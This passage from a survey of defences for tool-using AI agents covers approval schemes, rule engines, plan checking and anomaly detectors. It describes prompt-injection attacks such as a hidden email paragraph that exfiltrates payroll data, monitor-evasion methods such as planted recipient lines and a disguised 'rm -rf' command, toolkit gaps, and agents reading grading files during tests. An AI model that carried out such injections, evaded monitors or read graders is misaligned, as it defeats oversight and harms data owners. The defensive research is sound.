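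Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of these tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. The results therefore don't show how well the one-bit limit works in practice.

### Endorsing data or approving calls

If the planner has to read untrusted text and then act on it, the software can ask the user either to approve each consequential call or to endorse the text beforehand. For the to-do list of ten items, that means ten approvals or one endorsement. Endorsement saves effort when the text leads to more than one consequential call, but it adds an unnecessary question when the text leads to none.

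But the user isn't agreeing to the same thing in each case. If the list has a hidden eleventh item, with separate approvals she would see an eleventh request and could refuse it, whereas after an endorsement the agent would carry it out without asking. Separate approvals help only if she is still paying attention at the eleventh request. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, so fewer questions may get more careful answers, though the paper doesn't test this.

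Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to reduce the number of questions. It differs in three ways:

- The tool descriptions include the policy for each tool, so the planner can predict which calls the software would refuse.
- Before it inspects a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
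- The planner then chooses whether to ask for endorsement. In one test, the user wanted a summary of her appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner noted that neither required a consequential call, read the text without endorsement, and finished without asking her anything.

The planner can't ask the user to make private data public in the same general way. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because the right answer depends heavily on who would receive the data, so the decision is better made when approving a particular call.

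They tested the agents on AgentDojo and counted the approvals or endorsements each needed across all the tasks it completed. They also measured the share of tasks each completed without any. The basic agent in these tests needs approval for every consequential call, as many commercial agents do.

| Model | Approvals: basic | Approvals: FIDES | Approvals: PRUDENTIA | No approval: basic | No approval: FIDES | No approval: PRUDENTIA |
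|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA did best with GPT-5, needing less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. With GPT-4o it did worse than FIDES on both measures, so the extra planning seems to help only models that can plan well. The approval count excludes tasks the agent failed, which makes an agent that fails often look better. FIDES with GPT-4o needed 7.8 approvals, but it completed only 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited help, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

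No real users took part. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a person would approve legitimate ones and reject any that came from an injection. It is generous to assume people would reject the injected calls, given what the researchers report about confirmation fatigue. They also warn that an attacker might manipulate the information in an approval request, and they leave the design of such requests to future work.

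With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as a basic agent with labels, and about twice as much as FIDES. The difference was only four to six US cents a task, and the researchers had not tried to reduce it.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that operate a web browser, using a benchmark called WASP. The agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for programmers, where an attacker has placed instructions in the text of a post or an issue. An attack counted as successful if it diverted the agent from its task, even if the attacker's final goal failed. Across four models and two sites, 14.6% to 61.1% of attacks succeeded against the basic agent, and none succeeded against PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 per task. PRUDENTIA completed more tasks than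 the basic agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and the same number in the eighth, probably because the attacker's text could no longer distract the planner.

These results are good, but the tasks are easy. Every task in WASP is data-independent, such as upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading it. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES gets similar results on these tasks. It would be much harder for an agent to read a discussion and reply to the best argument.

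### Recovering from an over-restrictive label

Both kinds of question interrupt the user, and a plain refusal gives the agent little idea of what to try instead. *APPA* describes software that responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways to proceed. Reading more data can't help if the context's label is too restrictive, because combining labels never makes them less so. The software therefore searches a fixed set of other steps that the company has registered in advance:

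- Complete a missing prerequisite, such as a manager's review that must come before a refund.
- Get a ruling from an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The ruling covers one exact call and leaves the context's label as it was, so the agent can't reuse it for a different recipient.
- Run the data through an approved program that removes secrets or personal details.
- Read the data in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the agent's context.

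The child branch works much like a quarantined model with typed answers, but the software creates it only when the agent needs one. Suppose a support agent must read a public complaint and then update an internal database. If it read the complaint directly, its context would become untrusted and the software would refuse the update. Instead, it starts a child branch and specifies the form of the answer beforehand, such as a ticket number, plus a severity and a component, each from its own fixed list. The child reads the complaint and fills in the form. The software checks that each value is of the permitted kind, returns the values to the parent and discards the child's context.

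The child starts with the parent's label, so an agent can't escape an existing restriction by starting a branch. The child may also have tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model. If it sends an email, the software can't undo that by discarding the child.

A hostile complaint could still lead the child to report a trivial problem as critical, because checking the form of an answer doesn't establish that it is true. *APPA* treats the returned values as untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided to trust values of that form, so the parent's label stays the same only if the company has accepted this risk in advance. A ruling has a similar weakness, since an authority that is itself a model may approve the wrong call.

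The paper tests the design on AgentThreatBench, a published set of 24 attack tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across three models. Depending on the model and the instructions, the agent completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of the tasks on AgentThreatBench and between 87% and 91% on Bench-Corp. In the most informative test, which removed parts of the system, completion on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from an average of 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either case, so these ways to recover made the agent more useful without weakening its security in these scenarios.

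The comparison with FIDES in the same paper is less informative. FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of them. *APPA* uses FIDES policies written by its own team, which omit several constraints that Bench-Corp tests, such as the exact recipient of a message, the order of steps, or a limit of one release. An agent can't enforce a constraint that its policy omits, so these attack rates are weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with policies written for the same scenarios.

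## Rules checked before each tool call

Labels describe data, but many of a company's rules concern the calls themselves. A refund may need a manager's review first, or a report may go out only once. A company can enforce such rules with a runtime monitor, whose designer makes three choices:

- **What the monitor observes.** It may see only the requested call, with its tool name and arguments, or it may also see the tools' results and the history of the session. Some monitors also read what the model writes about its reasons.
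- **When it decides.** Before a call runs, a monitor can still prevent the harm, but it has to decide quickly. During a session, it can look at several calls together and stop the agent partway. Afterwards it has the full record, but nobody can recall an email.
- **What it can do.** It may block a call, ask a person, write an entry in a log, or revoke the agent's credentials so that later calls fail.

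A tool call's result doesn't exist until the call runs, so rules checked beforehand in Agent-C, a monitor described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), can refer only to the results of earlier steps. Many deployments therefore combine checks before a call with validation and rollback afterwards, according to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

Some monitors compare each call with written rules, while others compare it with the usual pattern of calls and flag any departure. If the assistant opens the payroll file at three in the morning, it may break no rule, but the second kind of monitor could still flag the call. With written rules, the company can see exactly why the monitor blocked a call, but the monitor misses anything nobody thought to forbid.

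### From a tool call to a decision

A rule engine is a program that checks tool calls against written rules. It sits between the model and the tools, at the point in the agent loop where the software would otherwise run the call.

1. The software parses the call into a subject (the user or agent making the request), an action (the tool) and a resource (the file, account or address the call affects), plus any other arguments. It takes the subject from the user's login and not from anything the model wrote.
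2. The engine finds the rules that apply and evaluates them in ordinary code, outside the model. The same call with the same history always gets the same decision.
3. If the rules disagree, the engine applies a fixed order of precedence. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in dotnet with the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists four options: any refusal wins, any permission wins, the rule with the highest priority wins, or the most specific rule wins.
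4. The engine returns a decision, which is usually to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to using Microsoft's engine in another agent framework, adds an option to "steer", in which the software sends the model guidance in place of a hard block.
5. The software runs the call or tells the model about the refusal, and records the decision.

The company also has to choose whether the engine allows or denies calls that no rule covers. Allowing them lets through calls that the rules should have blocked but missed, while denying them stops some legitimate work.

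### Three rules for the office assistant

Suppose the personnel department often emails job applicants, so the company can't forbid outside email altogether. It writes three rules:

- **A rule on a tool:** only members of the personnel department may call read_payroll.
- **A rule on an argument:** refuse send_email if the body contains a bank account number.
- **A rule on a sequence:** once read_payroll has returned the file, refuse any message to someone outside the company for the rest of the session. Web searches count as outside messages.

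In this version of the payroll theft, the hidden paragraph asks only for names and salaries.

| Call | Tool rule | Argument rule | Sequence rule | Payroll read so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Allow | Allow | Allow | No |
| read_payroll, for the personnel officer | Allow | Allow | Allow | Yes |
| send_email to the "auditor", with salaries | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Yes |
| send_email to her manager, with the summary | Allow | Allow | Allow | Yes |

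Each call is acceptable by itself, and only the combination is harmful. With the sequence rule, the officer can still write to applicants in any session in which the assistant hasn't opened the file. If ⧫ means "at some earlier point in the session", the monitor refuses a call when

outside_message ∧ ⧫ payroll_read

To apply this rule, the monitor must store one bit per session. This bit is a crude confidentiality label because it covers the whole session and doesn't show who may read the file. The monitor would therefore block a harmless email to an applicant if the assistant had opened the payroll file an hour earlier.

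Like a label, the bit has to stay with the data, so the company must store it with anything the assistant saves in its long-term notes and pass it to any other agent the assistant gives work to.

### What the monitor has to remember

Some sequence rules need much more than one bit. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compare two banking sessions with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate session, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the lookup shows that the user has paid this supplier before. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of an email. A monitor can tell the sessions apart only if it remembers which accounts earlier lookups returned. It then flags a transfer to payee *p* when

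transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬⧫ known_payee(*p*)

The researchers tested this rule on recorded AgentDojo sessions with GPT-4o, without running an agent. A simpler rule, which flagged any transfer without an earlier approval, caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also flagged 11 of the 25 harmless sessions (44.0%). With payees remembered, the rule caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 6 harmless sessions (24.0%). That sample is small, but remembering payees also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700 harmless sessions from many models.

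An attacker can also tamper with the monitor's memory. At first, the monitor accepted a payee as known if the account number had appeared earlier in text formatted as a recipient or sender field. The researchers planted a single line in that format, and the monitor then accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. With a similar rule for email recipients, the figure was 99%. They fixed this by accepting only values returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat this check.

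Other rules depend on times, counts or approvals. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one that allows an export only if someone consented within the last 24 hours, and another that flags the third use of a device within six hours. They recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the approval, the session, and the state before and after the call.

Existing attack datasets lack most of these fields. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an explicit approval, because the simulated user sends only one message, an instruction at the start. Their main test used five general rules that required an earlier approval for risky actions such as deleting data or sending it out. With no approvals to find, the monitor just flagged risky types of tool. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless sessions. The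 researchers consider this good enough to select sessions for human review, but not to block calls automatically. A company whose staff do approve actions might see fewer false alarms, though this test didn't measure how many.

### AgentTrust

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a monitor aimed mainly at coding agents, which run commands on a computer. It turns each proposed call into a record with one of 11 action types, the tool, its parameters, the exact command, the session and the time. It then processes the record in several steps:

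1. It rewrites the command in up to nine ways to expose disguises, without running any of it. For example, `r=rm; $r -rf /` deletes everything on the machine, but a filter searching for `rm -rf` would miss it.
2. It compares every version of the command with 170 rules and keeps the most severe result.
3. It checks the session for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it out.
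4. It returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A call runs only after "allow" or "warn", and "review" passes the decision to a person or a second policy. If the monitor itself fails, the verdict is "review".

| Test set | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions let through | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
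| 630 scenarios | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.04 ms |

For the larger set, the paper also reports 96.7% correct verdicts in another table.

These results come only from Yang, who wrote the rules and built the test sets. Yang used the 300 scenarios to develop the rules. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on those scenarios, and the next, with 68 rules, scored 94.0%. When the larger set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the larger set as a test on unseen cases. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the rules cover actions Yang had already considered, and we should expect lower accuracy on new ones.

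The tests of individual components are more informative. Removing the rewriting step raised the share of dangerous actions let through in the larger set from 6.4% to 15.7%. Removing the check for sequences eliminated most of the delay, which fell from 1.77 to 0.22 ms on the smaller set, and changed nothing else. Each scenario is a single action in a fresh session, so no sequence could occur, and nobody yet knows how well the check works.

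A general-purpose language model checking the same 300 actions let through only 2.3% of the dangerous ones, but it took 1.3 seconds per action and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones.

AgentTrust also runs in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent's software can skip the monitor. AgentTrust therefore doesn't meet the condition that no member of a trust domain can alter the mediator.

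### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source, in seven packages that a company can install separately. The toolkit sits between the MCP client and the servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before they reach the model, checks each call against the company's rules, and inspects the replies.

Microsoft reports an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile. An agent guided only by written safety instructions violated the policy in 26.67% of cases. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four hostile scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. This is evidence against relying on instructions alone, but it doesn't measure the toolkit's effect. PolicyLayer, a vendor, says Microsoft's figure with the toolkit on was 0%. That would be unsurprising if Microsoft wrote the rules with those scenarios in mind,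 and it means little unless the toolkit also allowed the valid requests.

Microsoft is also the only source of figures for the delay. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 ms, but that messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 ms because of signature checks and the network.

The same document openly describes what the toolkit misses. As of spring 2026, it checked each call separately, so if the rules allow an agent to read a database and to post in Slack, the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The payroll theft involved the same weakness. The company can search outgoing text for suspicious patterns or limit the number of calls, but Microsoft had only planned rules for sequences of calls. The toolkit's log also records whether it allowed a call but not whether the call succeeded, so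 the log alone can't establish whether the agent received a file.

Another risk is that the toolkit allows every call when no rules are loaded, even though it denies a call if an error occurs while evaluating a rule. With no rules loaded, the dashboard can still show an agent as "governed".

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

A CaMeL agent writes its whole program before any tool runs, so software can check the order of the calls in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds this check to CaMeL.

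1. The software converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. The map includes both branches of every condition. At each loop, it allows the program either to repeat or to leave.
2. The software marks each point with the tool called there, the tools called earlier, and whether any argument may come from an untrusted source.
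3. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the map, tests the company's rules. These are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the software asks the planner to repair the program. No tool has run yet.

If AG means "at every point on every path", the office assistant's sequence rule becomes

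AG(read_payroll → AG ¬outside_message)

A check made before the program runs has less information than a check made at the moment of the call. For example, if the program will take a recipient's address from an email, the early check can't determine whether that address is outside the company. The software must either refuse to run the program or leave the decision until the call.

A check of the whole plan can also enforce rules about what the agent must do, such as resolving or escalating every incident ticket it opens. A monitor that checks each call separately has no call to block when the agent skips a step.

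Nikolaou and colleagues compared their check with CaMeL's own policies on AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made the same decision on 59 of 75 plans. Another 22 plans failed the user's task under both. Most disagreements involved facts known only at runtime, such as who may read a file. Because the test included no attacks, it measures agreement with CaMeL's policies, not resistance to attackers.

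They also wrote seven rules for a simulated security team and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that violated it. Their system caught all seven violations, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what the notation can express more than how often it would help. They say that checking a plan takes much less work than running it, but they give no times. The system's developers produced all these results, though other researchers built AgentDojo. The method needs a complete plan, so it can't check an agent that chooses one call at a time.

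### Who writes the rules, and from what text

The main objection to written rules is that nobody can write them for open-ended tasks, because the officer may ask the assistant for almost anything and the company can't foresee every harmful sequence of tool calls. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the resulting trade-off, in which stricter rules reduce the risk of a catastrophe but may block unusual but harmless requests.

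Some evidence supports the objection. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to STAC, a set of 483 attacks that cause harm by combining calls that are harmless on their own. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks. The other 136 ended in actions outside the five classes the rules cover, such as changing a spam filter. In about 29% of all cases, the harm involved the meaning of text, which rules about the structure of calls can't check.

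The objection is weaker when a rule protects a particular asset. The company can forbid the agent to send outside messages after it reads payroll data, without knowing what the officer will ask for next week. It is much harder to write rules in advance that permit only what each new task requires.

Some researchers therefore generate rules for each task. In CaMeLoT, a model reads the user's request and proposes requirements in ten fixed forms, such as "this tool only after that one" or "only these tools may change anything". Ordinary code rejects proposals that name unknown tools and translates the rest into temporal logic. The proposals listed exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but for only 12 of the 16 banking tasks. The fixed forms made the output more reliable. When four models wrote the logic directly, the best produced only valid formulas for 96 of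 the 97 tasks and the worst for only 12.

A valid rule can still be too loose. If a user asks for a summary of the weekend's emails to be sent to the manager, a model might propose a rule that allows only send_email to change anything. The payroll theft would satisfy that rule, because the attacker also uses send_email. The rule has to name the manager as the only permitted recipient.

A rule's safety also depends on what the model read before drafting it. If the model has seen only the officer's request and the list of tools, a stranger's email can't affect the draft unless she pasted a stranger's text into her request. If it has already read the inbox, the hidden paragraph could lead it to add the "auditor" to the permitted recipients. The engine would then enforce the attacker's rule, even though it evaluates rules outside the model.

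*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a gate that takes its rules, approvals and list of tools only from trusted sources. Text that an attacker could have written may inform a call but can't authorise it, and a model's proposal stays untrusted until trusted code validates it. For example, a log from a failed software build may name the file that needs fixing. Trusted code can check the path and accept it for one field of the call, but the log can't choose the tool or mark the change as approved. In the author's own tests on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised call got through, but the agent safely completed only 231.

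This separation works poorly for the to-do list that arrives by email. A rule drafted from the officer's request alone would permit either almost nothing or almost everything. The software could draft a rule from the list and ask her to approve it, but approving that rule carries the same risk as endorsing the list itself.

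## Detecting anomalous tool calls

A tool call, or a sequence of calls, is anomalous if it departs from a description of normal use that a designer has written or software has learned from examples. A monitor that flags anomalies might catch an attack that no written rule covers, but the calls it flags are often harmless, and it can miss harmful calls that look ordinary.

There is little research on detecting anomalous tool calls. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only 4.7% of them dealt with the point at which an agent acts, through its tools or by running code.

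### Three meanings of "anomalous"

A tool call can be anomalous because it is rare among all the calls a company's agents make, because it differs from how this user or agent behaved in past sessions, or because nothing in the user's request requires it. A call can be anomalous in one of these senses and normal in the others, and none of them is enough to tell whether the call is harmful.

| Call by the office assistant | Rare | Unlike past sessions | Unlike this task | Harmful |
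|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports the payroll for the yearly audit, as the officer asked | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Searches the web for an abbreviation while summarising emails | No | No | Yes | No |
| Emails salaries to the fake auditor while summarising emails | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends a payslip, as the officer asked, to an address that an attacker supplied | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row shows the payroll theft. Personnel staff open the payroll file and write to outsiders every day, so these calls look out of place only because the request was to summarise emails. Nothing in the last row is anomalous in any of the three senses.

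Agents also take unrequested actions when no attacker is involved. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that records every command, file and network connection an agent uses. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, so a monitor that stopped every unrelated action would have interrupted those runs. In 7% of the passing runs, the agent read the files used for grading.

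Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, compared "unlike this task" with "unlike past sessions" on the same attacks. For the first, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else, and writes a plan of the tools, arguments and order that the task needs. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. For the second, software describes a user's last 20 calls as a list of numbers φ, which covers how often each tool appears, how varied its arguments are, and the timing. Leaving out a small correction term, it then measures the distance from that user's normal behaviour:

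*D*(φ) = √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

Here μ is the user's average, and Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. A change in a number that is usually steady therefore counts for more than the same change in one that often varies widely.

Shavit joined recorded AgentDojo tasks into long sessions for 12 invented users and set each detector to flag 5% of harmless calls. The table gives the share of attack calls each detector caught.

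| Attack | Unlike this task | Unlike the user's past sessions | Unlike earlier in the same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected calls in a normal session | 76.2% | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| Another person takes over the session | 5.3% | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| Behaviour drifts gradually towards another person's | 5.0% | 12.8% | 14.9% |

Checking calls against the plan was no better at detecting a takeover than random flagging, which would catch 5%. The model writes a plan for each new request the intruder types, so the resulting calls fit the plan. The behavioural detectors did somewhat better against takeovers but missed most injected calls, which were too few to change a user's overall pattern much.

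The plan often omits something the task needs, so harmless tasks get flagged. In a separate replay of 76 tasks, the strictest version cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40.4% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which let the agent read the user's own data freely and ignored the order of calls, flagged 25.4% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks reach a harmful step. The replay used recordings from a 2024 version of GPT-4o and assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another route. The same attack failed in all 20 runs when Shavit tried it on GPT-5.2 with no defence, so these rates describe older agents.

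### Learning from attacked sessions

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on recordings of harmless and attacked sessions. The detectors take only the tool calls and responses as input, so a company could run one without access to the model's internals.

The software turns each session into a graph with one node per call. It links consecutive calls. It also links two calls if text from the start of one call's response reappears in the other's arguments, which suggests that data passed between them. In the payroll theft, this would link read_payroll to the call that emailed the salaries out. But the software skips responses of more than 1,000 characters, so a long payroll file would not create this link.

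Zavrak compared two ways of describing a tool call, by its metadata and by its content. The metadata is the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. The content description is two embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 here) that a small language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A graph network then adjusts each node's description using the nodes linked to it, combines the descriptions, and scores the session.

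RAS-Eval, the main dataset, has 80 tasks such as managing a calendar or searching a database. It contains 605 harmless sessions from eight models and 3,797 attacked sessions, in which a simulated attacker changed the tools' arguments, their responses or, in 81.9% of cases, both. ATBench has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. It covers 2,084 tools, but a typical session has only two or three calls.

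For RAS-Eval, Zavrak kept the tasks in the training sessions separate from those in the test sessions. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector may otherwise learn to identify each task by its tools and flag the tasks whose training sessions were mostly attacks. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With metadata, AUROC was 0.640 on new tasks but 0.898 when Zavrak split the sessions at random. With content, the random split raised it from 0.891 to 0.992. A published score from a random split may therefore overstate how well a detector will handle new tasks.

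Metadata alone was barely useful, with an average score of 0.640 across three runs that varied widely (standard deviation 0.106). Using content raised the best graph network's score to 0.917, and simpler methods did as well or better. All four detectors in the table used content. Recall is the share of attacks the detector flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flagged.

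| Detector | RAS-Eval: AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | ATBench: AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% | 0.762 | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 0.758 | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% | 0.743 | 65.3% | 31.4% |

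Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Their only input was the average and maximum of each embedding dimension across the session, without the graph or the order of the calls, so nearly all the useful information in this data was in the text. This may be partly because the RAS-Eval attacks mostly change what the calls contain rather than which calls the agent makes.

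All the detectors did much worse on ATBench, where they flagged at least a fifth of the harmless sessions and still missed more than a third of the attacks. Zavrak attributes this to shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

Even the RAS-Eval results may be too favourable. Every attack in that dataset targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise glm-4-flash's writing style. Zavrak checked that a detector couldn't identify the model from metadata, but couldn't rule out that it could do so from content. Both datasets also come from research, and attacks on real companies may look different.

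Training also depended on labelled attacks, which most companies don't have. Zavrak tested a version that learned first from harmless sessions alone and then from a small number of labelled ones. With a tenth of the labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.686 on RAS-Eval, while the same kind of network without the initial training on harmless sessions reached 0.800. This result is discouraging for efforts to catch new attacks by studying normal use.

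### Why one changed argument is hard to see

Recall depended heavily on what the attacker had changed. These figures are for the graph network in a single run.

| What the attacker changed | Test sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 0.368 |

The last figure means the detector caught 21 of 57 attacks. With so few attacks tested, the true rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other rates.

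If an attacker replaces the account number in a payment, the call's embedding barely changes, because the new number has the same form and the rest of the call is unchanged. The detector then summarises the session partly by averaging over its calls, so in a session of *n* calls, a change of δ in one call's embedding moves the average by only δ/*n*. The embedding also covers only the first 512 characters of the arguments, so the detector misses any change after that.

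The number is wrong only because the user meant to pay somebody else, and the detector doesn't receive the user's request, so a better embedding would only partly help. A rule that stores known payees, like the one Kekatos and colleagues tested, is better suited to this attack because it compares the number with earlier lookups.

### Other learned detectors

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a system that learns from harmless sessions only. It infers the order in which tools are normally called and splits each session into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then choosing a hospital department. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The system flags a new session that contains an unseen unit or breaks one of the conditions.

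TraceAegis tests its detector on two agents with fixed workflows, one that directs patients to clinics and one that files purchase requests. Using the model that performed best on the clinic agent, the detector caught 96.3% of that agent's abnormal sessions and 93.3% of the purchasing agent's. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 3% and 7% of their harmless sessions, respectively. In a test inside a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 deliberately altered call sequences. These are good results, but both main test agents follow nearly the same steps every time, which the office assistant does not.

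In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find mistakes in agent runs. They took about 31,700 correct runs and inserted an error into a copy of each, such as a wrong argument, a needless loop or carrying on after the task was done. The trained model caught 82.5% of the faulty runs, but it named and described the exact faulty step in only 53.8%. General-purpose models without this training did so in less than 10%. A high TrajAD score is evidence of poor work more than of an attack, since an agent that cleans the same table twice is anomalous but harmless.

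*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) shows how a detector can fail when it has seen too little normal work. Del Rosario trained a language model on 80,851 examples, about 90% of them focused on attacks, then tested it on 30 recorded workflows. It labelled 10 of the 15 harmless workflows malicious, a false positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. One of the ten, which queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, was misclassified as data theft. The model labelled only nine of the 15 real attacks malicious. Telling it that most office workflows are harmless, with examples, changed none of these figures. Thirty workflows are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the model recognised none of the harmless ones, so it clearly had not learned what normal work looks like.

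### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of 7.1% may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how common attacks are, since harmless sessions usually outnumber attacks by a wide margin. Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Nobody has a reliable figure for π in ordinary companies, so suppose it is one in 1,000, and that a company runs Zavrak's boosted trees on 100,000 sessions:

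- 100 sessions are attacks, and the detector flags 0.927 × 100 ≈ 93 of them.
- 99,900 sessions are harmless, and the detector flags 0.071 × 99,900 ≈ 7,093 of them.
- Of the 7,186 alarms, 93 are real, or about 1.3%.

At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 600 hours finding 93 attacks, and would probably stop looking carefully well before the end.

The same detector looks far better on a test set with many attacks. In the table, only the share of attacks changes.

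| Mix of sessions | Share that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 86.3% | 98.8% |
| One attack in 12 sessions | 8.3% | 54% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.13% |

For half the alarms to be real at one attack in 1,000, true and false alarms must be equal in number, so

*f* = π*r* / (1 − π) = 0.000927 / 0.999 ≈ 0.09%

A false alarm rate of about 0.09% is about 77 times lower than the rate Zavrak measured. RAS-Eval has too few harmless sessions to confirm such a low rate. A fifth of its 605 harmless sessions is about 120, so a single false alarm among them would be a rate of 0.8%. A tester would need about 3,200 harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.09%.

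A detector's false alarm rate also depends on whether a paper counts sessions or calls. Shavit's detectors flagged 5% of harmless calls, in sessions of about 51 calls. If those false alarms were independent, about 93% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.95⁵¹) would contain at least one.

A company can raise the score needed for an alarm, but then it misses more attacks. It can also add a second check, as Shavit did by having a reasoning model review the flagged calls without seeing any tool results that might contain an injection. In the versions that let the agent read the user's own data freely, the reviewer cleared 22% to 25% of the false flags and none of the harmful calls. If a reviewer did equally well on the 7,186 alarms above, about 5,300 false ones would remain, and the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 1.7%.

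A detector this imprecise may still help decide which sessions to inspect. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) proposes using a lightweight detector to select sessions for a resource-intensive inspection of their contents. In the example, the company would inspect 7.2% of its sessions, which would include 93 of the 100 attacks. This works only if the second inspection is very accurate. A company that already inspects everything it sends out would gain little.

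### Would narrower trust domains help?

Dividing tools into trust domains should make normal use easier to describe. With five tools, the office assistant can make 5³ = 125 sequences of three calls. An agent in an email domain with only read_inbox and send_email can make 2³ = 8, and a web search or payroll lookup from that domain would be suspicious by itself.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports that when all normal mail stayed inside the company, checking for an outside recipient was enough to separate attacks from harmless sessions. When staff also wrote to outsiders for legitimate reasons, the check flagged all of those messages. A company could therefore give internal mail its own trust domain and use this check there, but it would still need another method for the domain that handles mail to job applicants.

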